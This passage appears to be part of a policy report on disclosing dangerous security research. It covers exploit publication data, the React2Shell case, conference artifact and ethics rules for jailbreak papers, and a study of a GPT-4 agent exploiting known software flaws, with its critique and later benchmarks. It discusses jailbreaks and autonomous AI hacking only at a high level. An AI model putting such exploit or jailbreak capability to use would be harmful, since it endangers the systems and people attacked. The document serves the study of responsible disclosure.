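- without public code: (3.7 − 1.3) / (100 − 6.5) = about 2.6%

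Attackers were nearly eight times as likely to exploit a flaw if exploit code for it was public. Among the exploited flaws, those with public code also had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. But four out of five flaws with public code had no recorded attacks, and about two thirds of the exploited flaws had no public code. The eightfold difference also has causes other than publication. A flaw in popular software gives both researchers and criminals a reason to write an exploit, and researchers sometimes write one because attacks have already begun.

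More recent data come from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies early access in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these companies with others that lacked access. Relative to Chinese technology companies, the companies with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed. The number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to large non-Chinese companies, roughly in line with disclosures. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change.

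More published exploits therefore did not automatically lead to more attacks. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most promising flaws. But there were only about 6.5 exploited flaws a month across all 13 companies, so the data rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise. Vendors also usually publish a vulnerability together with a fix, so the study has little bearing on exploit code released before a patch.

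Mosk also shows that, among the exploited flaws in these companies' products that became public between January 2024 and March 2026, attackers were already using 57% on the day of publication. Withholding exploit code could not have stopped those attackers, although it might have kept others from exploiting the same flaws.

### A patch can also inform attackers

A patch gives attackers information about the flaw it fixes, even if nobody publishes exploit code. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, compared attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and published flaws with a patch. On average, the flaws with a patch attracted the most attacks.

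This average combines two different patterns. A patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, though they slowly rose again later. A patch for a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. Arora and colleagues also found that attacks on secret flaws slowly increased until publication and then fell quickly.

Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to find the mistake it fixes, and many users will not have installed the patch yet. If researchers withhold an exploit on the day of the patch, attackers must still write their own, but they already know where to look. How long this delays them depends on how hard the exploit is to write.

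### React2Shell

Withholding the exploit code gave defenders about an extra day in the case of React2Shell, one of the most serious flaws of 2025. The flaw was in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. It let strangers run their own commands on certain web servers and received the highest possible severity score. Lachlan Davidson reported it to React's developers at Meta on 29 November 2025. Meta and its partners published a warning and a patch on 3 December, and Davidson held back the exploit code.

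Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports scanning and attempted attacks within hours of the announcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* reports that Amazon Web Services named two groups linked to Chinese state interests among the attackers. The exploit code others published in those hours was of little use. Datadog Security Labs found that the first public version did not work, and some versions were visibly AI-generated.

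Davidson (2025) reports in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that a working public exploit appeared about 30 hours after the flaw was announced. He released his own several hours later. The US government added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on the morning of 5 December, according to the time-stamped updates in Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). In *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), the Japanese national response team, JPCERT/CC, describes an organisation that several attackers broke into within a short time and whose website was defaced.

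The 30 hours, like the seven weeks in the BadUSB case, do not measure how long independent rediscovery takes, because the announcement and the patch had shown everyone where to look. Davidson's four days of private warning probably helped more, since they let the developers release a patch with the announcement.

The public exploit's effect is harder to determine. In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of Rapid7, a security company, writes that attackers used a public exploit for React2Shell to target more than 50 organisations within hours. But attempts began about a day before working code was public. Many of the earliest attempts may have failed, and skilled groups may have had their own exploits.

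McKee nevertheless argues for publishing exploit code. He concedes that unskilled attackers run code they do not understand, but he thinks that skilled ones will write their own exploits anyway and that defenders need the code to test whether their systems would detect an attack. He adds that AI models can now turn an exploit into detection rules within seconds. The first attempts to exploit React2Shell fit his view that skilled attackers write their own code. Kenna's finding that signatures came later when exploit code came out early counts against his view that publication helps defenders, but only for code released before a patch, and those data end in 2020.

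React2Shell was unusually easy to exploit, but attackers have become faster in general. Al Alsadi and colleagues cite a case in which attackers used a newly disclosed exploit within 22 minutes. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 serious new vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Google's figure for the average time between a patch's release and the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, which means that attacks began a week before the patch on average.

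These figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few that they used for months before a patch can lower the average a lot. A negative average is also weak evidence about exploit code that researchers publish afterwards. But it does mean that a 90-day embargo protects users less often than it once did, because attackers more often already know of the flaw.

### How exploit developers decide what to release

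Statistics on attacks leave out the people who write exploit code. For *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people from five continents who develop proof-of-concept exploits. Most interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The team checked many of the accounts against public records, and some developers demonstrated their exploits on screen.

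Several of them wait for a patch. One gives users a few months to install it before he publishes. Another withholds finished attack tools for a year or two, until he thinks everything is fixed. A third sends his complete code to a national authority but does not want it public. Someone else rarely shows his real code even to vendors, because he has heard of exploits appearing online a few days after people submitted them.

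The developers also differ on what counts as a proof of concept. For some, crashing a program is enough. Others accept only automated code that anyone can run with the same result, and one described the ideal as a tool that takes over a system once the user types in its address. The more polished version is no harder to check, but it takes less skill to misuse. One developer said that writing such tools was the most enjoyable part of the work, so people can end up writing more dangerous code because they enjoy doing the job well.

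The vendor's response affected their decisions more than any other factor. One developer reported a flaw to Microsoft, got no useful reply and put his script on the web. A patch arrived three days later. The timing suggests that publication prompted the patch, though Microsoft may already have been preparing it. Sharing also led to harm. A second developer had helped write a full exploit that "ended up in the wrong hands" and affected several organisations, after which he distanced himself from such work. The first developer also said he had discussed another early finding in an online community, where a member turned it into an attack that briefly took down Microsoft servers.

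Al Alsadi and colleagues recommend that vendors acknowledge reports within 48 hours, name a technical contact and give regular updates. Their sample of 16 developers is too small to show how common any of these choices is. All 16 were men, the team found many of them through professional networks, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Even so, one developer admitted that he used to sell exploits and once kept a Facebook flaw to himself for about two months because it was useful to him.

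### Which of these conditions hold for AI models

The case for waiting until a patch exists is strongest when the patch removes the flaw and users install it. Even with ordinary software, users often don't install patches promptly. Kenna's 2021 report found that organisations needed about 22 days to fix half of their vulnerabilities in Google and Microsoft products, but roughly 900 days for Linux and SAP software. For AI models, the case for waiting depends largely on whether a company runs the model itself or lets people download it.

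| Condition | Ordinary software | Model run by its provider | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fix exists | Usually | Often for a single prompt, less often for the underlying weakness | Perhaps in a new version |
| The fix reaches those who need it | Slowly, as each user installs it | At once, for all users | Not if a misuser keeps the old version |
| The fix reveals the flaw | Often, because attackers can compare versions | Only through changes in the model's answers | Partly, because people can study both versions |
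| Outsiders can count attacks | Partly, with sensors in many companies | Only if the provider shares its records | Hardly at all |

A provider that runs its own model can protect its users better than most software vendors can, because one change covers every user and attackers cannot reverse-engineer the update to find the flaw. If researchers warn the provider and it fixes the problem, most of the danger that Mitra and Ransbotham measured between announcement and protection disappears for that model. However, other providers' models may have the same weakness, and they remain exposed if those providers don't know about the fix.

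Fixes are less certain for AI models than for software. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), a comparison of disclosure in security and AI, stresses that a vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the specific attack that exposed it. If a provider blocks a published jailbreak template but the model still complies with a reworded version, publication after the "patch" resembles publication before it, and Kenna's data look worst for defenders when publication comes before a patch.

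With downloadable models, the person who would have to install the fix may be the one misusing the model. A company with a vulnerable web server wants the patch, even if it is slow to install it. But someone who uses a jailbreak to get dangerous instructions has no reason to switch to a safer version, and the people those instructions could harm have nothing to install. An embargo still delays misuse, but it cannot give users time to patch, and the evidence from software does not show when it should end.

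## USENIX Security: share the artifacts or explain why not

A conference has to decide when to release a dangerous attack, because its committee must accept or reject each paper by a set date, whether or not anyone has a fix. Its rules determine what authors must hand over before that date. USENIX Security revised those rules for each of its 2025, 2026 and 2027 editions, and it lists jailbreaks among the topics it accepts. Machine-learning conferences also publish jailbreak papers, under their own rules.

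### Three editions of one rule

USENIX Security first made sharing artifacts the default for its 2025 edition. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) told authors to share their code, data and scripts openly or give a detailed justification for withholding them. Its only example of a good reason was a licensing restriction. Authors did not have to produce the artifacts until after acceptance, so reviewers might have accepted a paper without seeing them. Authors who promised to share but didn't risked a ban from future editions.

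Every 2025 paper also had to discuss ethics, even if its authors thought ethical questions did not apply to them. They had to argue that both the research and its publication were ethical. The organisers warned that they might reject a paper that neglected possible harms "regardless of its quality and scientific value".

For 2026, USENIX moved the artifact deadline up to the day of submission so that reviewers could use the artifacts. Each paper needed an "Open Science" appendix listing everything necessary to evaluate its contribution and how the committee could get it. The accepted reasons for withholding material now included preventing others from using an attack "before defenses are deployed".

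That wording suits a software flaw with a patch on the way better than a jailbreak, because nobody may be able to say when the defence against a jailbreak is complete. For 2027, USENIX gives "adversarial risk" as a reason for not sharing artifacts, with no time limit.

The 2027 rule also separates releasing an artifact to the public from sharing it with reviewers, which the 2026 rule treated together. Authors may keep a dangerous artifact from the public, but they should still submit it to the reviewers "if at all possible" and mark it as not for release. USENIX gives non-disclosure agreements and legal constraints as examples of reasons to withhold something even from reviewers. It does not mention danger as a reason, but does not rule it out.

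For attack papers, this is the most useful change of the three years. Under the 2026 wording, a team could argue that its jailbreak was too dangerous to share, and if the reviewers agreed, they had to judge the success rate from the text. Under the 2027 wording, reviewers should normally have access to the code. Readers still have to take the result on trust, but they can rely on reviewers with no stake in it as well as on the authors.

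For 2027, USENIX Security has also made the ethics appendix "strongly encouraged" instead of compulsory and stopped inviting replication papers, which test whether earlier results hold up. Researchers who want to recheck a published attack therefore have one less place to report their findings.

### One dangerous paper, step by step

Suppose a team has found a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. The team's artifacts are the attack code, the templates, the models' harmful outputs, dated logs and the scoring code. The dates below come from the first of the two 2027 submission cycles, and the steps after acceptance follow the 2026 procedure.

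The team should begin by telling the developers. In its 2026 ethics guidelines, USENIX expects researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, because others may discover it independently. It may reject a paper if the researchers delayed without convincing reasons. For a flaw that affects many organisations, USENIX suggests going through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models fits that description. Authors must also state whom they told and what happened. Lent and colleagues did not find this clearly stated in any paper they reviewed.

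The paper is due on 25 August 2026. The team then has three days to upload the artifacts and may not change them afterwards. In the Open Science appendix, the team could offer the logs and scoring code to everyone, and the attack code, templates and outputs to the reviewers only, with a reason for each. The links must not identify the authors or track visitors.

Under USENIX's 2026 Call for Artifacts, reviewers had the final word on the reasons for withholding artifacts. If they disagreed with a justification, the authors had to submit the artifacts or lose the paper. The call gives zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no patch yet, as an example of material that authors may sometimes withhold on ethical grounds.

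Authors who have a good reason to withhold one artifact must still share the rest. For example, if the reviewers agree that the templates are too dangerous to publish, the team still has to publish the scoring code. USENIX suggests two repositories, one for the sensitive material and one for everything else. Both have to be in an archive that stores files permanently, so GitHub and personal websites do not qualify. USENIX recommends Zenodo, a research archive run by CERN, which can hold the sensitive material as a restricted-access artifact. If authors restrict material that is not sensitive, USENIX withdraws its acceptance of the paper.

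USENIX does not specify who should receive restricted files or how soon the authors must answer a request. A team could deposit its templates, satisfy the rule and then refuse everyone who asked. The deposit would still preserve the files in case the team changed its mind.

After the acceptance notices on 3 December, the artifact evaluation committee checks that the team has posted everything it promised. In 2026 the committee also compared these files with the ones the reviewers had received. In USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, on its artifact website, the conference threatens to reject a paper immediately, even after conditional acceptance, if its team doesn't share the artifacts publicly and permanently. Authors are exempt for any material they withhold with a justification the reviewers accepted.

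The team can then choose to ask the committee to run the artifacts, which can earn two badges. "Artifacts Functional" means the material works as the paper describes, and "Results Reproduced" means the committee obtained the main results with it. At least two members examine each artifact, and they must keep it confidential and retain no part of it afterwards. USENIX explicitly allows exploits under embargo and files that will never be public. USENIX's *Submission instructions* for 2026 require authors to clearly flag code that performs malicious or destructive operations, so that the evaluators can take precautions before they run it.

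A paper can therefore earn a "Results Reproduced" badge for code that the public will never see. Readers get an independent check of a success rate without getting the attack, which makes this the best part of the procedure for a jailbreak paper. However, the committee tests the attack within a few weeks, on whichever versions of the models the companies are running at the time, so the badge can't replace the code if someone questions the result two years later.

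Finally, the team can ask for an embargo on the paper itself. First-cycle papers normally go online after the final versions are due on 14 January 2027. An embargo delays publication until the symposium opens on 11 August, giving developers almost seven more months. That gives them 50 weeks from submission, far more than the 60 to 90 days that Lent and colleagues recommend. An embargo makes no difference to second-cycle papers, which come out on 11 August anyway.

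The embargo ends on that day whether or not the developers have fixed anything. If the jailbreak also works on downloadable models, the team has to rely on the restricted repository, which has no end date, and on leaving the riskiest details out of the paper.

### The risk of a leak

Dangerous code sent to reviewers can leak if the submission system is insecure. On 16 January 2026 an attacker broke into HotCRP, a website that many computer science conferences use to handle submissions. According to HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026), the attacker downloaded the PDFs and attachments of about 500 papers submitted to CCS 2026, another leading security conference. The flaw let any author download other people's submissions, but not choose a particular one. HotCRP has since fixed it, and ACM CCS (2026) contacted the affected authors the same day.

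USENIX Security uses the same software. Authors put the links to their artifacts in the paper, so anyone who steals the PDF also has the links. The links are not allowed to track visitors, so the authors might never learn that a stranger had used them. The ban on tracking protects reviewers' anonymity, which is a sensible trade-off for most papers. For a working attack on a system that millions of people use, a conference could protect the artifacts with a password and send it separately to the assigned reviewers.

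The breach suggests that reviewers should receive only what they need to test the claim. They rarely need a full set of harmful outputs, for example, when a sample would show how the authors scored them. But the breach is not a good reason to withhold code from reviewers altogether, because the thief got a roughly random batch of papers, most of which probably contained nothing dangerous.

### Three other conferences

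The other leading security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). A team submitting the same jailbreak would face different requirements at each.

| Conference | Do authors have to share artifacts? | What can they do with attack code that is too dangerous to publish? |
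|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Yes, or explain why not | Give it to the reviewers in confidence if at all possible |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Yes, or explain why not | Justify withholding it, and preferably offer a partial or redacted version |
| IEEE S&P 2026 and 2027 | No, but the organisers strongly encourage it | Keep it, or have it evaluated and release it later |
| NDSS 2027 | No, but the organisers strongly encourage it | Keep it |

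CCS now has the policy closest to USENIX's. ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers* for 2026 requires authors to include an Open Science appendix and provide the artifacts within three days of the deadline. Under ACM CCS's author template, they may cite "deployment risks if adversarial methods are released prematurely" as a reason for withholding artifacts. Unlike USENIX, CCS also encourages authors who can't share everything to provide partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts that still let reviewers assess the method. For a jailbreak paper, these could be the real attack template with its key passage removed, or the complete attack code with harmless requests in place of the dangerous ones.

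At IEEE S&P, sharing code is voluntary, so authors can withhold it without giving a reason. The conference will evaluate an exploit under embargo if the authors will eventually release it, but not "proprietary artifacts that will never be publicly released". IEEE has kept that wording for 2027. A template withheld for safety is not proprietary in the usual sense, but the organisers also expect everything they evaluate to become public. Attacks too dangerous ever to release therefore seem to be ineligible for evaluation, even though an outside check would be most valuable for them.

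ACM CCS took the opposite view in 2025. Its *Call for Artifacts* opened the evaluation to artifacts that were not public and promised to keep them confidential. NDSS strongly encourages authors to release the artifacts from accepted papers and submit them for evaluation, and its *Artifact Evaluation* describes this as optional.

### What the artifact counts show

*USENIX Security*, a web page of statistics on the conference's artifacts, gives figures from before and after the mandate. Its 2026 row covers only the first of that year's two cycles.

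| Edition | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 138 | 119 | 96 |
| 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 |
| 2025 (first year of the mandate) | 394 | 204 | 150 |
| 2026 (first cycle) | 149 | 51 | 44 |

Under the 2025 version of USENIX's *Submission instructions*, every accepted paper had to go through the availability check. The number of available artifacts nearly tripled that year, after hardly changing in 2024. The size and timing of the increase are good evidence that the rule caused most of it. Some of it may also come from growth in the conference, since the page gives the number of artifacts but not of accepted papers.

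The number of reproduced results rose much less, from 99 to 150. As a share of available artifacts, it fell from 70% to 38%, and in the first cycle of 2026 it was 30%. The mandate covers only availability, and authors still choose whether to have their artifacts run. Before 2025, artifacts came from volunteers who mostly wanted the badges. The mandate brought in many others who did the minimum, so the lower share does not mean that the artifacts got worse.

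Among artifacts that earned the functional badge, the share with reproduced results changed far less. It was 79% in 2024, 74% in 2025 and 86% in the first cycle of 2026. At IEEE S&P 2026, where the whole process is voluntary, secartifacts, a website that collects evaluation results, lists 46 functional artifacts and 37 reproduced ones (80%). When authors ask for a full check, evaluators seem to reproduce their results about as often as before.

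For most papers, the mandate ensures that files exist but doesn't require anyone to have run them. This still helps anyone who wants to rerun an experiment later. But if an attack paper has only the "Artifacts Available" badge, a reviewer can't tell from the badge whether the reported success rate is right.

The counts also omit what matters most for dangerous research. They do not separate attack papers from others or public files from restricted ones, or show how many authors asked to withhold something and how often reviewers refused. In 2026, authors could tick a box to say that artifact evaluation did not apply to their paper, and those papers may be missing from the figures. If reviewers accept nearly every justification, the rule is much weaker than it sounds, and nobody could tell from these numbers. USENIX could settle the question by publishing how many justifications it received,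 the reasons given, and how many it rejected.

### Ethics sections and box-ticking

More is known about the ethics requirement. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a paper for CCS 2026 by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, starts from the premise that the four leading security conferences had introduced ethics rules without saying what the rules were meant to achieve. The team analysed 99 calls for papers from these conferences, the oldest from 1998, and 37 review forms. They also interviewed ten senior researchers, most of whom had chaired a programme or ethics committee, and ten junior ones.

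The history they reconstruct begins with botnets, networks of hijacked computers. Around 2009, researchers who studied them disagreed about whether they could ethically infiltrate one. The debate led to the Menlo Report of 2012, a set of ethical principles for research on information technology. USENIX still recommends its four principles as a starting point:

- **Beneficence** means weighing the harms of the research against its benefits.
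- **Respect for persons** concerns people's rights, such as the right to informed consent.
- **Justice** concerns who bears the risks and who gains.
- **Respect for law and public interest** includes being open about what the researchers did.

For a jailbreak paper, these principles can conflict. Publishing the templates may do more good than harm overall because it helps developers, but the people harmed never agreed to the risk. When principles conflict, the 2026 guidelines tell authors to explain how they chose between them and to accept that the right choice is sometimes not to publish.

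The conferences were slow to take up the Menlo Report. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call for papers in 2013, in one sentence, and none of the four cited the report until 2022. By then they had to respond to a scandal over researchers at the University of Minnesota, who had deliberately submitted flawed code to Linux, the open-source operating system, without asking its developers. IEEE S&P had accepted their paper for 2021. In 2022 IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees. Reviewers flag a paper, one or two committee members question its authors, and the committee advises the programme chairs, who decide.

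Hantke and colleagues sorted the goals their interviewees mentioned for ethics rules into four groups: preventing harm to the outside world, building shared norms among security researchers, making individual researchers think about their work, and protecting the field's reputation. These goals can require different rules. Rejecting a harmful paper may deter others, but it does not undo harm the experiment has already caused, and the paper can still appear elsewhere. One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four conferences and accepted at another.

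Half of the interviewees complained that even a single conference changes its guidelines from year to year, as USENIX Security has done. The interviewees liked the idea of one ethics committee for all four conferences, rating it 4 out of 5 on average, but the researchers had told them to ignore practical obstacles. Several still raised doubts about funding and staffing.

According to Hantke and colleagues, USENIX Security rejected more than 20% of the papers in the first 2025 cycle, mainly because they lacked the newly compulsory ethics section. Doupé (2025) quotes the programme chairs' figures in a conference talk, *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*. The chairs rejected 350 of the year's 2,385 submissions for breaking the submission rules, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. If 245 papers were more than 20% of the first cycle, the second cycle had at least 1,160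 submissions, and its rejection rate was about 9% or lower. Authors evidently learned to include the section, but we can't tell from these figures whether they thought harder about ethics.

Two junior interviewees said they copied text from other papers or had a language model write their ethics section. A senior researcher compared strict ethics rules to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse the same password everywhere. But more than half of the interviewees said that writing the section helped them reflect on their work. A key argument for making it compulsory was that the papers with the most ethical problems come from authors who do not realise that ethics applies to them. The study included only 20 interviews, and the volunteers probably care more about ethics than most, so it cannot show which response is more common.

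Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the section compulsory, with clearly defined exceptions. Authors could answer a few standard questions and certify that they qualify for an exception. USENIX has instead stopped requiring the section from every paper for 2027, and CCS 2026 required it only from papers that raise ethical concerns. The difference may be small for attack papers, because people who write jailbreaks usually know that their work raises ethical questions, and reviewers can still ask for more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds.

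The Open Science appendix, which remains compulsory, could suffer from the same box-ticking, because "Withheld because of adversarial risk" is easy to copy from one paper to the next. Reviewers can guard against this by insisting on seeing the artifacts in confidence, which would reveal whether a team has any to show. Hantke and colleagues were specific in their own appendix. They withheld the interview transcripts because readers might identify the participants, and released the interview guide, the coding scheme, the survey data and the analysis scripts.

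But the appendix covers only what the authors share and why they withhold the rest, not whether they warned the developers. That question belonged in the ethics section, which is now optional. Authors of a 2027 paper could therefore justify withholding their attack code and satisfy every compulsory rule without saying whether anyone who could fix the flaw knows about it, unless reviewers ask.

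## A study of GPT-4 exploiting software that withheld its prompts

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) reported that an AI agent could break into software by itself. They told OpenAI, whose GPT-4 model ran the agent, before publishing, and kept their prompts private at OpenAI's request. The paper circulated widely among security executives and investors, and critics soon complained that nobody could check its main claim.

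### Fifteen known flaws

The four researchers, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, studied one-day vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that some users have not patched. They collected 15 in open-source software, including WordPress plugins and a Python package, and left out any they could not reproduce. Fourteen were in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the other came from a 2017 academic paper. The agent attacked only isolated copies of the software.

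The agent was simple. It had 91 lines of code, a prompt of 1,056 tokens (words or parts of words) and tools that included a browser, a terminal and web search. In the prompt, the team encouraged the agent to be creative and keep trying. They ran it five times on each flaw and checked by hand whether it had succeeded.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when the agent could read the CVE description, and one (7%) when it could not. GPT-3.5, eight open models and two widely used security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none. Fang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might have an "emergent capability", one that weaker models lack entirely, but said this needed more investigation.

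GPT-4's 87% success rate is the share of flaws it exploited in at least one of five attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. The security tools' 0% success rate means little, because the team could not run them on several of the flaws and did not expect them to exploit anything on their own. Because the study tested only 15 flaws, each one changes the result by almost seven percentage points.

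The paper identifies nearly every flaw by its CVE number and describes the agent's design, but it leaves out the prompt, the code and the logs of what the agent did. The researchers explain why they withheld the prompt, which they offered to share on request, but not why they left out the code or the logs.

According to Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own*, OpenAI wanted to stop criminals from repeating the experiment, which is a plausible aim. But Daniel Kang, one of the four researchers, also told Axios that the work technically broke OpenAI's terms of service and that the team could have lost its access to GPT-4. When a company has that much power over the researchers who test its product, reviewers have an extra reason to ask for the withheld material.

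Fang and colleagues had run into the same problem with other researchers' work. They note that an evaluation by Mary Phuong and colleagues got much weaker results, and that it is hard to know why because details of the agent it tested are not public. They suspect the prompt explains the difference.

### Did the agent look up the answers?

Ten days after the paper appeared, the security researcher Chris Rohlf published a detailed critique, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He pointed out that the agent could search the web. He looked for public exploits and found them for 11 of the 15 flaws. Most were only a few lines long, and the official database entry for each flaw linked to them. The agent might therefore have found a working exploit online and run it, which takes much less skill than devising one.

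The team had stressed that GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended. The model is unlikely to have learned those exploits in training, but it could still have looked them up.

The other results don't settle whether the agent devised its exploits or looked them up either. It would do far worse without the description in both cases, because it would need the description to know where the flaw is or what to search for. The weaker models could have failed at both tasks, since the team found them much worse at using tools.

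In his own test, Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, and it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contain. This is weak evidence, because he tested only one flaw and did not have the team's prompt.

His count of public exploits is more useful, because it limits how much of the agent's success web search can explain. If he missed none, at least two of the agent's 13 successes (13 − 11) involved flaws with no public exploit. The agent may therefore have devised its own exploit for between two and 13 of the 15 flaws (13% to 87%). Even two may be too high, because a detailed advisory can describe most of an attack without including the code.

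The logs could have narrowed that range quickly by showing what the agent searched for and which pages it opened. OpenAI had asked the team to keep only the prompts private, which the team could have removed from the logs. Where an exploit was already public, a log of the agent using it would have given attackers little help.

Dated logs would also have resolved two smaller discrepancies. Axios reported that the team did most of its testing in January 2024, but the paper dates 11 of the flaws between 31 January and 18 March. Axios may have misunderstood, but the timing matters because the agent could not have looked up an exploit before anyone had published it. The paper also states that GPT-4, without the descriptions, identified 55.6% of the flaws from after its training. That percentage matches five out of nine, but no whole number out of 11.

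Rohlf went further and argued that releasing everything would have put nobody at risk, because people should assume that criminals already have similar tools. His argument is strong for the logs but weaker for the prompt, because he gives no evidence of what criminals had in 2024. If the team was right that a good prompt turns a weak agent into a strong one, the prompt would have been useful to both attackers and reviewers.

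Other specialists were sceptical. Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, told The Stack that the paper showed "no real evidence". Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology told Gregory (2024), in an interview for IBM, that the 87% figure might be an overstatement.

The team does not seem to have answered Rohlf directly. The Stack messaged the lead author and got no reply. Kang did tell Axios that many readers had taken the paper as a strong statement about what agents could already do, when "what we're really trying to show is actually the trends and capabilities". In Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024), he said that the agent did nothing an expert human couldn't do. He thus responded to the charge of exaggeration but not to the question about web search. TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day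 security vulnerabilities all by itself* reports that GPT-4 needed both the full description and information from the links in it. If that second-hand account is right, it supports Rohlf, because such links led to the exploits he found.

### What later tests showed

In June 2024 the same group published *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, in which several specialised agents worked together to exploit software flaws without being given descriptions of them. According to *AutoPentest* (2025), a later paper on a similar system, the researchers this time prevented the agents from searching for the flaws online. The agents exploited 53% of the 15 flaws within five attempts. This is better evidence that GPT-4 could devise exploits, but the group again kept its code private, so readers had to trust that the block on searching worked.

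Kang's group then built a test that other people could run. *CVE-Bench* (2025) contains 40 critical flaws in web applications, each with a copy of the vulnerable software and a reference exploit that proves the task is possible. The first results were far below 87%. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects published scores, lists them as 12.5% with a description of the flaw and 10% without. The tasks were different and probably harder, because only eight of the 15 flaws in the 2024 study were rated high or critical in severity. Even so, the gap suggests that 87% was a poor guide to how often agents of that period could exploit serious flaws.

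Outsiders could also check how CVE-Bench scored its results. An audit found problems with the original scoring, and the benchmark's second version corrected them. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the first version in February 2026, so that score may be too high.

The broader claim, that AI agents can devise exploits by themselves, is now well established. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) gave agents a previously unknown flaw that his own AI agent had found. The agents wrote working exploits, although none existed for them to look up. Heelan published the code and the agents' raw data. In *ExploitGym*, a larger test, Claude Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits.

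Kang was therefore right about the trend, and Rohlf's view that AI models posed no new danger to computer security no longer holds. But the success of later models cannot show how GPT-4 got its results in 2024, and the published evidence has still not established this.

Researchers have since adopted the controls that Rohlf wanted. *AXE* (2026), a study of agents that confirm whether reported flaws are exploitable, gave its agents neither internet access nor public exploits. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag* (2026) describes a way to check the logs of hacking exercises in which an agent must find a secret text called a flag. Like the approach in *AXE*, this check depends on someone keeping the logs, and it counts a success as genuine only if the log shows that the agent exploited the target before it saw the flag.

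### An audit of 54 papers

Happe and Cito's audit of papers on autonomous attack agents shows that the missing code and logs were not unusual for this kind of research. They found 35 of their 54 papers in Scopus, a database of mostly peer-reviewed publications, and added 19 preprints by following citations of two early papers. They included only papers that introduced and tested an attack agent, so the sample excludes benchmarks such as CVE-Bench and general evaluations of model capabilities.

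Happe scored each paper on 11 points drawn from the Menlo Report and the 2026 rules of six security conferences, and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models then scored the same papers, and the two researchers reviewed every disagreement. Five of the papers came from authors connected with the audit. The scores reflect what the papers report, so an author who took precautions without mentioning them gets no credit for them.

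Of the 54 papers, 31 (57%) recognised that someone could misuse the agent, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete mitigation. To count, authors had to do at least one of the following:

- report a new vulnerability or a bypassed safeguard to someone who could fix it
- withhold or restrict the agent for stated security reasons
- give defenders advice that was specific to AI attackers

Counting papers that give only general advice, such as keeping systems well protected, raises the share to 33%. By contrast, 91% of papers described how the researchers kept the agent from causing damage during their own experiments.

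For four of the eight papers, the only concrete mitigation was withholding or restricting material. Two of those four are the April and June 2024 papers by Fang and colleagues, so the audit counts the decision that Rohlf criticised as a precaution. The other four released code or prompts and reduced the risk in another way, so authors can share material and still mitigate risk. Only three of the 54 papers, including two by Fang and colleagues, reported telling an AI company about dangerous abilities the researchers had seen.

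### Silence and stated reasons

Only four of the audit's 54 papers withheld or restricted material for stated security reasons, while 23 did not mention availability at all. Only nine of those 23 mentioned possible misuse, so most of them probably did not withhold code as a precaution. Papers that released code or prompts mentioned misuse more often (70%). Happe and Cito calculated that the share of all papers with some mitigation rises to 70% if silence about availability is counted as a precaution, along with general advice to defenders.

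Peer-reviewed papers also omitted artifacts without explanation. The audit's figures imply that 21 of the 23 papers that did so were peer-reviewed, and that no peer-reviewed paper withheld anything for a stated security reason. Most of these papers predate the 2026 conference rules, so their reviewers may never have asked for an explanation. USENIX Security now requires authors to share their artifacts or explain why not.

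A stated reason is better than silence because others can test it. A reviewer can see that Fang and colleagues' explanation covers the prompt but not the logs, and can ask for the logs. Rohlf could argue that the risk was small because most of the exploits were already public. A reader can also ask whether the reason still applies now that GPT-4 is long out of date. If researchers say nothing, readers don't know whether the material still exists, whether the researchers would share it, or what would change their minds.

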